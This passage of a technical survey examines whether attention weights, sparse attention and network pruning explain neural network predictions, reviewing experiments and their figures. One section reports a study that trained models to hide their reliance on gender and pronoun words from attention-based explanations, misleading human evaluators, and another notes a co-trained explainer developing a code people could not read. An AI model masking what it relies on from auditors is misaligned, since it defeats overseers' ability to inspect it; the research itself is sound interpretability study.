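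Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the answer. The diagnostic supports that by testing whether the weights are useful to a different network, but it can't establish that the recurrent network itself relied on the words it weighted most. The adversarial models predicted well while their weights pointed to less useful words, so the useful information presumably reached the output by another route.

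### Attention trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, traced such routes. They chose words that a model should appear to ignore, such as "she" and "Mr", and added a penalty to its training:

−λ log(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the total attention on those words. The penalty is zero when *a* is zero, about 0.7λ when *a* is 0.5, and about 4.6λ when *a* is 0.99.

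One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, in data that the researchers had skewed so that gender was a useful clue. An ordinary recurrent network put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly. Penalising that attention during training reduced it to 0.08% without changing the accuracy. A network trained on biographies without gender words reached only 93.3% accuracy, so the penalised network was evidently still using those words.

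The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer, in a task where pronouns alone determined the correct label. BERT scored 99.9% with almost no attention on the pronouns, compared with 72.8% when the pronouns were withheld. The method worked less well on film reviews padded with irrelevant sentences, where hiding attention to the review cut a recurrent network's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

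Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students highlighted biographies, 50 for each version of the occupation model. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They rated the penalised model's misleading highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, slightly below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary model's.

To find out how the penalised networks worked, the researchers set attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. In the pronoun task, a recurrent network still got over 99% of answers right, because the hidden states of neighbouring words carried the information. A network with no mixing between words fell to about 50%, because it had been compensating for small weights by lengthening the pronouns' vectors. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on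 the original.

Developers don't normally train models this way, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary highlights mislead. But it does mean an auditor can't infer from low attention to a word that the model ignores it, at least without knowing how the model was trained.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

Part of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale, finding a second one doesn't undermine the first. Jain and Wallace want to know which words were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that under this stricter meaning it makes sense to ask whether other weights would do equally well, and that their own adversarial models should worry anyone seeking a single faithful account. On the evidence, they and Jain and Wallace disagree mainly about how easy alternative weights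 are to find and how much of the original attention's usefulness those alternatives preserve.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumptions behind these tests. Jain and Wallace's argument depends on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only when its reasoning is similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Erasure tests depend on a third assumption, that parts of the input contribute independently. All three assumptions can fail. For example, two networks might reach the same answers by different calculations, and erasing one of two redundant sentences changes nothing even if the model uses both.

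Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is unproductive to ask whether a method is faithful or not. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always differ from what the model did on some input. One counterexample therefore can't distinguish a useful method from a useless one. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. The 2019 results suit this approach, since attention did better in networks with little mixing and on notes with clear signs of diabetes.

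Attention weights can also be only partly faithful. They are never negative, so they can't show whether part of the input counted for or against an answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. Even when attention correctly ranks the regions of an image by importance, it may highlight one that pushed the model away from its answer.

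*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as a matter of degree. For a given set of interventions and a tolerance, an explanation is faithful if it predicts the effects of those interventions to within that tolerance. The definition also requires that training prepared the model for the altered states. Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights would fail this second condition, which states Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint more exactly.

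Faithfulness scores need checking too. Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that some popular tests can favour methods that keep more words, whether or not they chose the right ones. Human agreement cannot replace such tests, because *ICE* (2026) found no correlation, across three language models, between an explanation's faithfulness and its match with the reasons people gave.

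### Attention in large language models

A large language model has many sets of attention weights, because each attention layer contains many *heads* that compute separate weights. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model by current standards, has 16 layers of 32 heads, or 512 sets of weights for every token. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the explanatory value of attention contested, and notes that most earlier studies used classifiers.

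Large weights can be especially misleading in these models. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) documents this pattern across many kinds of transformer, and *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that such heavily weighted tokens add very little to the output. A token's contribution depends on its attention weight, the length of the vector that the head reads from it, and how well that vector aligns with the head's total output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a few of these tokens have long vectors and can dominate a head's output.

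Small weights can also mislead. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports that in a transformer trained on a number-theory problem, the positions for the primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. When the researchers swapped activations to measure causal effects, position 31 mattered most, though it received less than 1% of the attention in the head they list. Position 11 wasn't in the top ten, so the attention weights correctly singled out primes but not the ones that mattered most.

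Attention weights may also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. At the moment of decision, the forbidden word received 1.1% of attention when the model broke the instruction and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases.

The best evidence that attention weights can explain a prediction comes from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025). They define a token's influence as the change in the model's response when they remove the token. Attention averaged over all heads predicted this influence badly for one model, Phi-3.5-mini, so they learned a coefficient for each head. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed a random half of the tokens 32 separate times. They then fitted the coefficients so that the weighted sum of attention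 predicted the resulting changes in the model's response.

On new texts, the learned combination needed no further removals and did about as well as methods that run dozens of them for every text. It also worked when the training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task itself. So attention weights do contain reliable information about which tokens matter, but learning which heads to trust took experiments on the model and could not have been done from the weights alone.

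Even a correct list of influential tokens can be an inadequate explanation of a prediction. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The model does so because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but the researchers don't consider this a useful explanation because it leaves out why the model attended there.

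An attention head scores each pair of positions by comparing their hidden states. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break both hidden states into features, which splits the score into a sum over feature pairs. At "Sally", an important feature stood for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they suppressed it in the comparisons of a small share of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. The method explains a head's score for one position better than it explains the final weights, because each weight also depends on the scores of the other positions, and researchers still have to look by hand for what kept those scores low.

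## Does sparse attention explain more than ordinary attention?

Softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, so readers of a text shaded by weight have to decide which faint words to ignore. Several researchers have changed the formula so that most weights are exactly zero and the model determines which words are ignored.

### Attention with exact zeros

An attention layer first gives each position a score, which can be any number, and then converts the scores into weights that are never negative and sum to one. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a conversion that can produce zeros. Given a list of scores *z*, sparsemax chooses the list of valid weights *p* that lies closest to it:

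sparsemax(*z*) = the *p* that minimises ‖*p* − *z*‖²

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold makes the remaining numbers sum to one. For the scores (2, 1, 0.1), it is 1, which leaves weights of (1, 0, 0). Softmax turns the same scores into about (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). Under sparsemax, a position gets all the weight if its score is at least 1 higher than the next highest. If the top score were 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.75 and the weights would be (0.75, 0.25, 0).

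Later formulas let designers choose how sparse the weights are. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) presents *entmax*, a family of functions with a setting α that gives softmax at 1 and sparsemax at 2. At α = 1.5, the scores (2, 1, 0.1) become about (0.83, 0.17, 0). In *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018), Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues proposed *sparsegen*, which in its simplest form divides every score by 1 − λ and then applies sparsemax. Moving λ from 0 towards 1 widens the gaps between scores and makes the weights sparser, while a negative λ narrows the gaps. The same scores become (0.75, 0.25, 0) at λ = −1 and (0.575, 0.325, 0.1), with no zeros, at λ = −3.

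Martins and Astudillo hoped that zeros would help identify which inputs matter to a decision. When they tested sparsemax on judging whether one sentence follows from another, it performed about as well as softmax and gave weight to fewer words. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2018), in *Interpretable Structure Induction via Sparse Attention*, argued that the dense links in ordinary networks make it hard to tell which patterns trigger a prediction.

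Even when attention is sparse, each nonzero weight applies to a hidden state that may mix information from several tokens. Suppose sparsemax puts all its weight on the first hidden state, and 0.4 of that state comes from token one, 0.5 from token two and 0.1 from token three. The explanation then links the output only to token one, although token two contributed more. Making this attention layer sparser can't correct the mistake because the mixing happened before the layer.

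### Fewer hidden states, but not fewer words

Meister and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on three of Jain and Wallace's tasks: IMDb, SST, and the hockey and baseball posts from 20 Newsgroups. For each task they trained a small two-layer transformer and a recurrent network that reads text in both directions.

They first measured how mixed the hidden states were. They used gradients to estimate each word's share of the influence on a hidden state, then calculated the entropy of those shares, scaled from 0 to 1. A state that depends on only one word scores 0, and a state that depends equally on every word scores 1. The state in the example above, with shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, would score 0.86. The table gives the average scores.

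| Model | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Hidden states drew on many words whichever formula the model used. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage even more mixing, but these figures are weak evidence of the opposite. Sparsemax lowered the entropy in five of the six comparisons, though never by more than 0.10.

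They then repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradient and leave-one-out importance, for the hidden states as well as the words. Each entry in the table below, which labels leave-one-out importance "erasure", gives the average correlation (Kendall's τ) under softmax and then under sparsemax.

| Attention compared with | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recurrent network** | | | |
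| Words, gradient | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Words, erasure | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Hidden states, gradient | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Hidden states, erasure | 0.79 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.99 | 0.49 → 0.98 |
| **Transformer** | | | |
| Words, gradient | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Words, erasure | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
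| Hidden states, gradient | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Hidden states, erasure | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.25 |

In the recurrent network, sparse attention weights showed almost perfectly which hidden states mattered. Much of this improvement over ordinary attention is automatic. A hidden state with zero weight adds nothing to the sum passed to the final layer, so erasing it changes nothing. Such states therefore rank at the bottom both by attention weight and by the effect of erasing them.

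Overall, sparse attention was no better than ordinary attention at showing which words mattered. The score fell in seven of the twelve comparisons and rose in five, with an average change of about −0.01. The largest changes were a rise of 0.20 for the recurrent network on SST and a fall of 0.23 for the transformer on IMDb.

Some of the falls may come from the way τ handles ties, because all the words with zero attention are tied with one another. Meister and colleagues used a version of τ that allows for ties, but its maximum still drops when only one of the two rankings has many ties. Suppose sparse attention keeps 13 words of a 179-word review. Even if it picked the 13 most important words and ranked them perfectly, τ could not exceed 0.37 against a ranking with no ties. Softmax attention doesn't have this limit. So the recurrent network's fall from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDb is weak evidence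 that sparse attention chose worse words, and the rise on SST is more impressive because it happened despite the ties.

Meister and colleagues also varied the sparsity gradually using sparsegen, where, as they correctly state, a larger λ makes attention sparser. For each λ, they again used entropy to measure whether the prediction depended on a few words or many. The correlation between λ and this entropy was negative for both models on all three tasks, ranging from −0.41 to −0.94. This means that importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser, but they interpret it as importance spreading across more words. The conference version of their paper contains the same numbers and interpretation.

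It is hard to tell where the error lies. When Laha and colleagues introduced sparsegen, they made a similar mistake in one sentence, which reverses the two extremes of λ and contradicts their own formula. But misunderstanding λ would not make the argument sound. Meister and colleagues also report that attention agreed less with word importance on IMDb as λ rose, and they count this as evidence against sparse attention. If a larger λ actually meant denser attention, that result would favour sparsity. So unless the minus signs are misprints, one of the two results supports sparse attention.

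The entropy stayed high at every setting, so the predictions never depended on just a few words. This supports their main conclusion, that they found no evidence that sparse attention makes these models more interpretable, but it doesn't show that sparsity makes them less interpretable.

A model trained to attend differently may also store information in different places. When Meister and colleagues froze a recurrent network trained on IMDb and forced its attention onto other hidden states, accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, but it stayed at 90% when they trained a new network to attend differently from the first. The new network had presumably learned to put useful information in the states it attended to. Training with sparse attention could have the same effect, producing a few very important hidden states that summarise most of the text.

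A later survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), reports that the experiments by Meister and colleagues found a decrease in plausibility. This could mislead readers who know the technical sense of the word, since the study had no human participants. Meister and colleagues were using the everyday sense when they wrote that sparsity may make it "less plausible" that attention can explain a model.

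### Guessing the model's answer from a few words

An earlier study, *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), did involve people and reached a more favourable conclusion. It treated explanation as communication. An explainer sees a text and a classifier's answer, and passes on a few words from the text. A reader sees only those words, in no particular order, and guesses the classifier's answer. The score is the percentage of correct guesses.

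In most of Treviso and Martins' experiments, the reader was a simple program that adds up evidence from individual words. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the explainer passed on the four most attended words, and the program correctly guessed 78.7% of a softmax classifier's answers and 82.9% of a sparsemax classifier's. On news topics, with ten words, softmax scored higher, at 97.6% to sparsemax's 95.9%. They warn that such scores are comparable only when both explanations are for the same classifier. A classifier that relies on individual words will be easier for this program to imitate, however good the explanation is.

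For a single sparsemax classifier, they compared passing on every word with a nonzero weight with passing on a fixed number of top words. The scores were 93.2% and 93.3% on IMDb, 83.6% and 82.5% on Yelp reviews, and 82.0% and 82.9% on SNLI. Passing on every word with a nonzero weight worked about as well as choosing the number by hand. These lists averaged 13 words on IMDb, so the ceiling on τ in the example above is realistic.

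The human test used 200 IMDb reviews and 200 SNLI examples. Two people guessed the classifier's answer for each one. In SNLI, they saw the whole second sentence but only selected words from the first. The table gives the average number of words shown and the percentage of answers guessed correctly.

| Words shown | IMDb words | IMDb correct | SNLI words | SNLI correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, top words by gradient | 5 | 73.5 | 4 | 65.8 |
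| Softmax, top words by attention | 5 | 89.3 | 4 | 72.0 |
| 1.5-entmax, top words by attention | 5 | 89.3 | 4 | 70.0 |
| 1.5-entmax, all nonzero words | 27.2 | 86.5 | 12.9 | 75.3 |
| Sparsemax, top words by attention | 5 | 89.0 | 4 | 68.3 |
| Sparsemax, all nonzero words | 12.8 | 87.8 | 8.0 | 72.3 |
| Explainer trained with the program | 2.7 | 96.8 | 2.8 | 58.0 |

Words chosen by attention helped people more than words chosen by gradients, but sparse attention had no clear advantage over softmax. On SNLI, people did better when they saw every word with nonzero attention than when they saw only the top four from the same classifier. But the full lists were two to three times as long, so the gain came from showing more words. On IMDb, people did slightly worse with the longer lists.

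Meister and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Treviso and Martins found sparsity useful. The two studies measure different things, so they conflict less than the footnote suggests. Treviso and Martins tested whether a reader could guess a classifier's output from the words in an explanation. A reader who sees "dull" and "waste" can guess that the classifier judged a review negative, even if it didn't use those words. Meister and colleagues asked which words influenced the output.

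These measures can differ widely, as the last row of the table shows. Treviso and Martins trained an explainer together with the word-counting program, rewarding the explainer mainly when the program guessed correctly. On SNLI, the program guessed 93.5% of the answers correctly, while people guessed 58.0%. The explainer and the program had probably developed a code that people couldn't read.

Treviso and Martins argue that sparse attention is more faithful than a top-five list because the model itself selects the words. The model does select the hidden states, but their classifiers were recurrent, so a word whose own position has zero weight can still affect the output through its neighbours, as the pronouns did in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues.

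A model that selects words *before* mixing them avoids the problem, because unselected words never enter the classifier. Treviso and Martins compared two such methods, which are harder to train. On IMDb, the two classifiers were 87.0% and 91.1% accurate, compared with 91.8% for softmax attention. People shown an average of 39 and 24 words correctly guessed 79.0% and 83.8% of the classifiers' answers, respectively. These explanations accurately show which words the classifier could use, but they were not especially helpful to readers.

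### Cutting links throughout a language model

Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so researchers can limit that movement by making every attention layer sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* to two existing language models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and OLMo with 7 billion.

They added a gate to every possible link in every attention head. A head already compares a vector *q*ᵢ from the position that is reading with a vector *k*ⱼ from the position it might read. The gate uses the same two vectors:

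*A*ᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ), and 0 otherwise

Here σ turns any number into a probability. The head computes its softmax weights as usual and multiplies each one by its gate. Unlike sparsemax, it doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, so a head can read very little or nothing.

Training then reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss near a chosen target. The quantity to minimise is

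expected number of open gates + *μ*(loss − target)

The multiplier *μ* grows while the loss is above the target, which gives accuracy more weight, and shrinks while the loss is below it, which lets training close more gates. Without this automatic adjustment, researchers would have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo kept 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. Increases of this size lower the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. OLMo's scores on a range of benchmarks also stayed close to the original model's.

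The texts for GPT-2 were 64 tokens long, so 0.22% amounts to at most 0.14 links per position in each head. A head therefore attends to no token in at least 86% of cases. This largely removed the usual attention to the first token, which fell to almost zero from the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onwards.

The clearest example is a toy model that Draye and colleagues trained to add two-digit numbers. In an ordinary version, each position gathered information from all over the sum. The sparse version's attention resembled the method taught at school. Each digit of the answer attended first to the digits to be added, and then to the carried digit only when there was one.

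### What the smaller circuits show

Draye and colleagues used *activation patching* to look for circuits in the language models. They took pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and the same sentence with 1301 instead of 1363. The next two digits must be above 63 only in the first prompt. They replaced each head's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second, and ranked the heads by how much this reduced the model's preference for correct answers. They then froze all but the highest-ranked heads, and added more heads until the model recovered 90% of its original preference. They repeated the procedure for individual links.

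Across several tasks, circuits in the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than circuits in the original models. In a separate test of copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original 61. The main results come from ranking components separately for each prompt, but rankings averaged over a whole task gave similar results.

The reductions in circuit links are less surprising given that the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer links in total than the original, and the sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer. The circuits shrank by less than the models did, so each circuit takes up a larger share of the remaining links. The reduction in heads is more informative, because the gates act on links and the penalty does not directly encourage the model to use fewer heads for a task.

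Circuit sizes also depend on the search procedure, and circuit-finding methods have flaws. Draye and colleagues froze components at either zero or an average value and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. Their test measures whether the retained components are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary.

The main comparisons are also difficult to interpret because the sparse models received long additional training and the original models did not. The sparse GPT-2 was trained for another 1.2 million steps on short texts, partly to imitate the original model's predictions. Comparing it with a copy given the same extra training but no sparsity penalty would show how much of the simplification came from sparsity. Draye and colleagues trained such a copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but used it to test performance, not circuit size. Both the copy and the sparse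 version retrieved facts from long texts about 92% of the time.

Even if sparsity caused the whole gain, the small circuits describe the sparse model, so anyone who wants to explain the original GPT-2 can't simply rely on them. On two tasks, the most important heads in the two versions overlapped by 40–50%, but the individual links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues intended the model to reorganise and do not regard this as a failure.

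Sparse attention also helped explain *why* a head attends where it does, a problem that Kamath and colleagues had identified. Draye and colleagues took features from a sparse dictionary trained on each version of GPT-2 and traced how they influence one another through attention. In the sparse model, they needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the influence between two features. The calculation took minutes per prompt instead of hours, because closed gates have no influence and don't need to be checked.

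For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the prediction "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The researchers could then see what directed the sparse model's heads. Features for "opposite" and "large" marked the position to read, and features for the punctuation around the word caused the last position to attend to that position. This explains more than a list of attended words does, but it depends on a sparse dictionary as well as on sparse attention.

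None of these experiments tested whether people understood the sparse models better. Barez and colleagues, who include Draye, list human interpretability in their survey as a separate requirement from causal tests. They also credit sparse attention, in a table, with making attention patterns interpretable. The circuit results support the narrower claim that researchers have fewer parts to inspect and that those parts can reproduce most of the behaviour. Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits are not complete explanations.

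There is some reason to think sparse attention would help people understand a model. In the study by Wong and colleagues, workers learned more from five features about a sparse last layer than about a dense one. Similarly, a diagram of a few attention links should leave out less of a sparse model than of a dense one. But the links connect hidden states, so a person still has to know what those states contain.

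### Attention made sparse for speed

Many recent language models use sparse attention for a different reason: to reduce computation on long texts. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a solution in which a small component called a lightning indexer, which takes little computation, scores the earlier tokens. The main attention layer then reads only the highest-scoring ones.

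The resulting lists of tokens are too long to serve as explanations. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the indexer keeps 2,048 tokens. That is about 2% of a 100,000-token text, but the indexer removes nothing from a text shorter than 2,048 tokens, and the attention layer still spreads its weights over every selected token. DeepSeek also trains the indexer to match the model's full attention, so the selection is likely to have the same flaws that made the original weights a poor guide.

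In a later DeepSeek model, some attention links don't point to individual tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that 21 of the 41 layers with long-range attention in DeepSeek-V4-Flash select 512 entries each. The other 20 read a memory compressed by a factor of 128, in which one entry can combine information from many tokens.

Draye and colleagues argue that keeping a fixed number of links is a poor way to make a model interpretable, because every position must then read the same number of others, however many it needs. In their sparse GPT-2, most positions in most heads need none, so keeping even one link per position would keep far too many. Korznikov and colleagues observe that designers of sparse attention have aimed to reduce computation, not to make models interpretable.

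Developers have checked what these selectors choose, mostly by looking at pictures. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) shows that the heads select nearby tokens, the beginning of the text, and a few distant positions that differ between groups of heads. In two randomly chosen examples, *LISA* (2026) finds a similar mixture of recent tokens, punctuation and the first token, but it describes these examples as illustrations, not proof.

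*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) hid a fact on one line of a long text and asked the model about it. The indexer selected 58% of the tokens on that line, compared with an average of 22% across all lines, and it favoured the tokens that stated the fact. This is good evidence that the indexer finds relevant text, but the test didn't measure whether the selected tokens caused the answer or whether seeing them would help a person predict it.

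Proper interpretability tests of this kind of attention seem to be rare. One exception, *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026), studied a model that estimates a person's pulse from video of their skin. In each layer, a position can read only the positions that score highest for it, which removes much of the attention to areas that aren't skin. But information can still travel indirectly. If position C reads only B, and B read A in an earlier layer, A can influence C.

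The study traced these indirect routes with *rollout*, a method that multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. About half of the weight between different positions fell on positions that the selection had excluded. The resulting maps highlighted less skin but scored about as well as the raw attention weights on a test of faithfulness. A method that corrected for this leakage onto excluded positions highlighted more skin in every video. Zeros in one layer therefore show only which positions that layer could not read directly, so explaining the whole model requires following the links through every layer.

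## Is a pruned network easier to understand?

Pruning removes weights, usually from a trained dense network, whereas sparse attention limits which positions a model can attend to. Engineers prune networks to save memory and computation, and they can often remove most of an image network's weights without losing accuracy. If those weights did nothing useful, the network might be easier to understand without them.

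### Removing weights and starting again

The most common method, *magnitude pruning*, removes the weights closest to zero. Accuracy usually drops, so engineers then train the remaining weights a little more, which they call fine-tuning. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, returned the remaining weights to their starting values instead. Their procedure works like this:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
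2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest weights to zero and keep them there.
4. Rewind all the other weights to their values in the saved copy.
5. Train again, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the network is sparse enough.

*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives a typical pruning rate of 20% of the remaining weights per round. At this rate, 0.8ⁿ of the weights are left after *n* rounds, which is 64% after two rounds, 17% after eight and 11% after ten.

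The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network with random weights contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2024) notes that removing weights at random and then rewinding the others (resetting them to earlier values) doesn't work, so it matters which weights remain. In large networks, rewinding to the start of training often fails too. In his doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle (2023) found subnetworks that work when rewound to a point less than 5% of the way through training.

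A subnetwork counts as a winning ticket if it trains to high accuracy, whether or not anyone can understand it. It may not even be a simpler solution than the original. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found evidence that tickets retrain to the same regions of possible weights that the dense network had reached. They conclude that researchers could not have found these tickets without training the dense network first. (Gao and colleagues took a different approach and kept most weights at zero during training.)

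A network can also contain several tickets. In *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, Paganini and Forde (2020) used various methods to prune a small network that reads handwritten digits. Some of the resulting subnetworks were about equally accurate but had little or no overlap, and similarly accurate subnetworks made different mistakes. So a ticket is one way of doing the task, not necessarily the mechanism the full network used.

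### Recognisable units in a pruned image network

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) considers three hypotheses. Pruning might make a network more interpretable by removing weights that obscure a simpler function. It might make the network less interpretable, because a smaller network has less room to represent many recognisable concepts separately and has to compress them. Or it might make no difference until accuracy falls.

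They tested these hypotheses on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans images for patterns. Each of its units produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each location. Frankle and Bau used a method called *network dissection*, which compares these maps with images in which every pixel has labels for concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method marks the places where activation is in the unit's top 0.5%, then calculates

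overlap = (pixels with both the mark and the label) / (pixels with either one)

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept is greater than 0.05. This threshold is lenient, because a unit that marks as many pixels as are labeled "dog" passes even if only about a tenth of its pixels show dogs.

Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers, in three networks with different random starting weights. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their values from early in training. The paper describes removing the weights "with the highest magnitudes", but this appears to be a mistake, because the procedure it cites removes the smallest weights, and a network that lost its largest weights would be unlikely to keep its accuracy.

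In all three networks, accuracy and the number of interpretable units stayed about level until 16.8% of the weights remained, and then both declined. The number of different concepts the units recognised followed a similar pattern. When 11% of the weights remained, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those recognised the same concept as before. These results support the hypothesis that pruning makes no difference to interpretability until accuracy falls.

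Network dissection measures only what a unit responds to, but removing weights mainly simplifies how the network produces that response. A unit with a sixth of its original connections may be much easier to trace back to its inputs, even if it is no easier to identify what the unit responds to. Frankle and Bau didn't test this. They also kept the number of units fixed, and say that removing whole units might give different results.

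von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, did remove whole units in one version of their experiment. They pruned GoogLeNet, another image network, in three ways, by removing individual weights, whole units, or input channels. They used an automated score for how well a unit's example images show which other images will activate it. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was only 0.092.

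This is weak support for Frankle and Bau, because the score was also high for networks that von Rad and Seuffert pruned but did not retrain. Some of these networks classified only 0.1% of images correctly, no better than guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network that mainly distinguishes colours could have very predictable units and still classify almost at random.

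### What a pruned network looks at

Other studies have used *Grad-CAM*, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that support a classification:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)

Here *A*ₖ is the activation map of unit *k* in a late layer, and *α*ₖ is the average gradient of the class's score with respect to that map. A unit therefore contributes more if the score is more sensitive to it.

In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) pruned networks that classify birds and skin lesions, removing 10% of the remaining weights in each round. In their example of a rusty blackbird, the original network's heat map focused on the bird, but when about 23% of the weights were left, the map also highlighted the background.

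They also read recognisable concepts out of each network's internal representation and trained a simple linear model to classify images from them. For house sparrows, the original network's top three concepts were a grey breast, black upper parts and brown as the primary colour. With 23% of the weights left, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. The paper lists the top three concepts for each of ten bird species. Of the original network's 30 concepts, 19 were still in the top three for the same bird with 90% of the weights left, 12 with 73% left, and 6 with 23% left.

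These changes are hard to attribute to sparsity. When about 28% of the bird network's weights remained, its accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48%, so it was no longer a winning ticket. The concept lists may also be unstable for other reasons, since 11 of the 30 concepts dropped out after only the first 10% of the weights were removed. For example, a grey breast and a grey belly often occur together, so retraining alone might change which one ranks higher. A comparison with an unpruned network retrained in the same way would have helped to settle this.

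The concept lists may not describe the network's own decisions either. Ghosh and Batmanghelich trained the linear model to predict the correct labels, not the network's answers. When the bird network was 48% accurate, the linear model was 66% accurate, so the two must often have given different answers.

Grad-CAM itself can also fail. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tested pruned networks on medical images. Heat maps stayed largely consistent under one pruning method, but under extreme sparsity the gradients could collapse and make the maps meaningless, even when the activations were preserved. A changed heat map can therefore result from a failure of Grad-CAM as well as from a change in which parts of the image the network uses.

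Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Less Is More*, tested whether pruning helps people understand a network. They pruned the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights, and fine-tuned it to recognise ten kinds of object. Online workers saw only the 10% of each image that Grad-CAM ranked most important and tried to identify the object. The table gives the percentage of 2,500 answers in each category; the rest were wrong.

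| Weights kept in the pruned layers | Correct | Don't know or none of these |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.8 | 9.8 |
| 1/2 | 86.4 | 9.0 |
| 1/4 | 82.1 | 12.6 |
| 1/8 | 81.2 | 13.4 |
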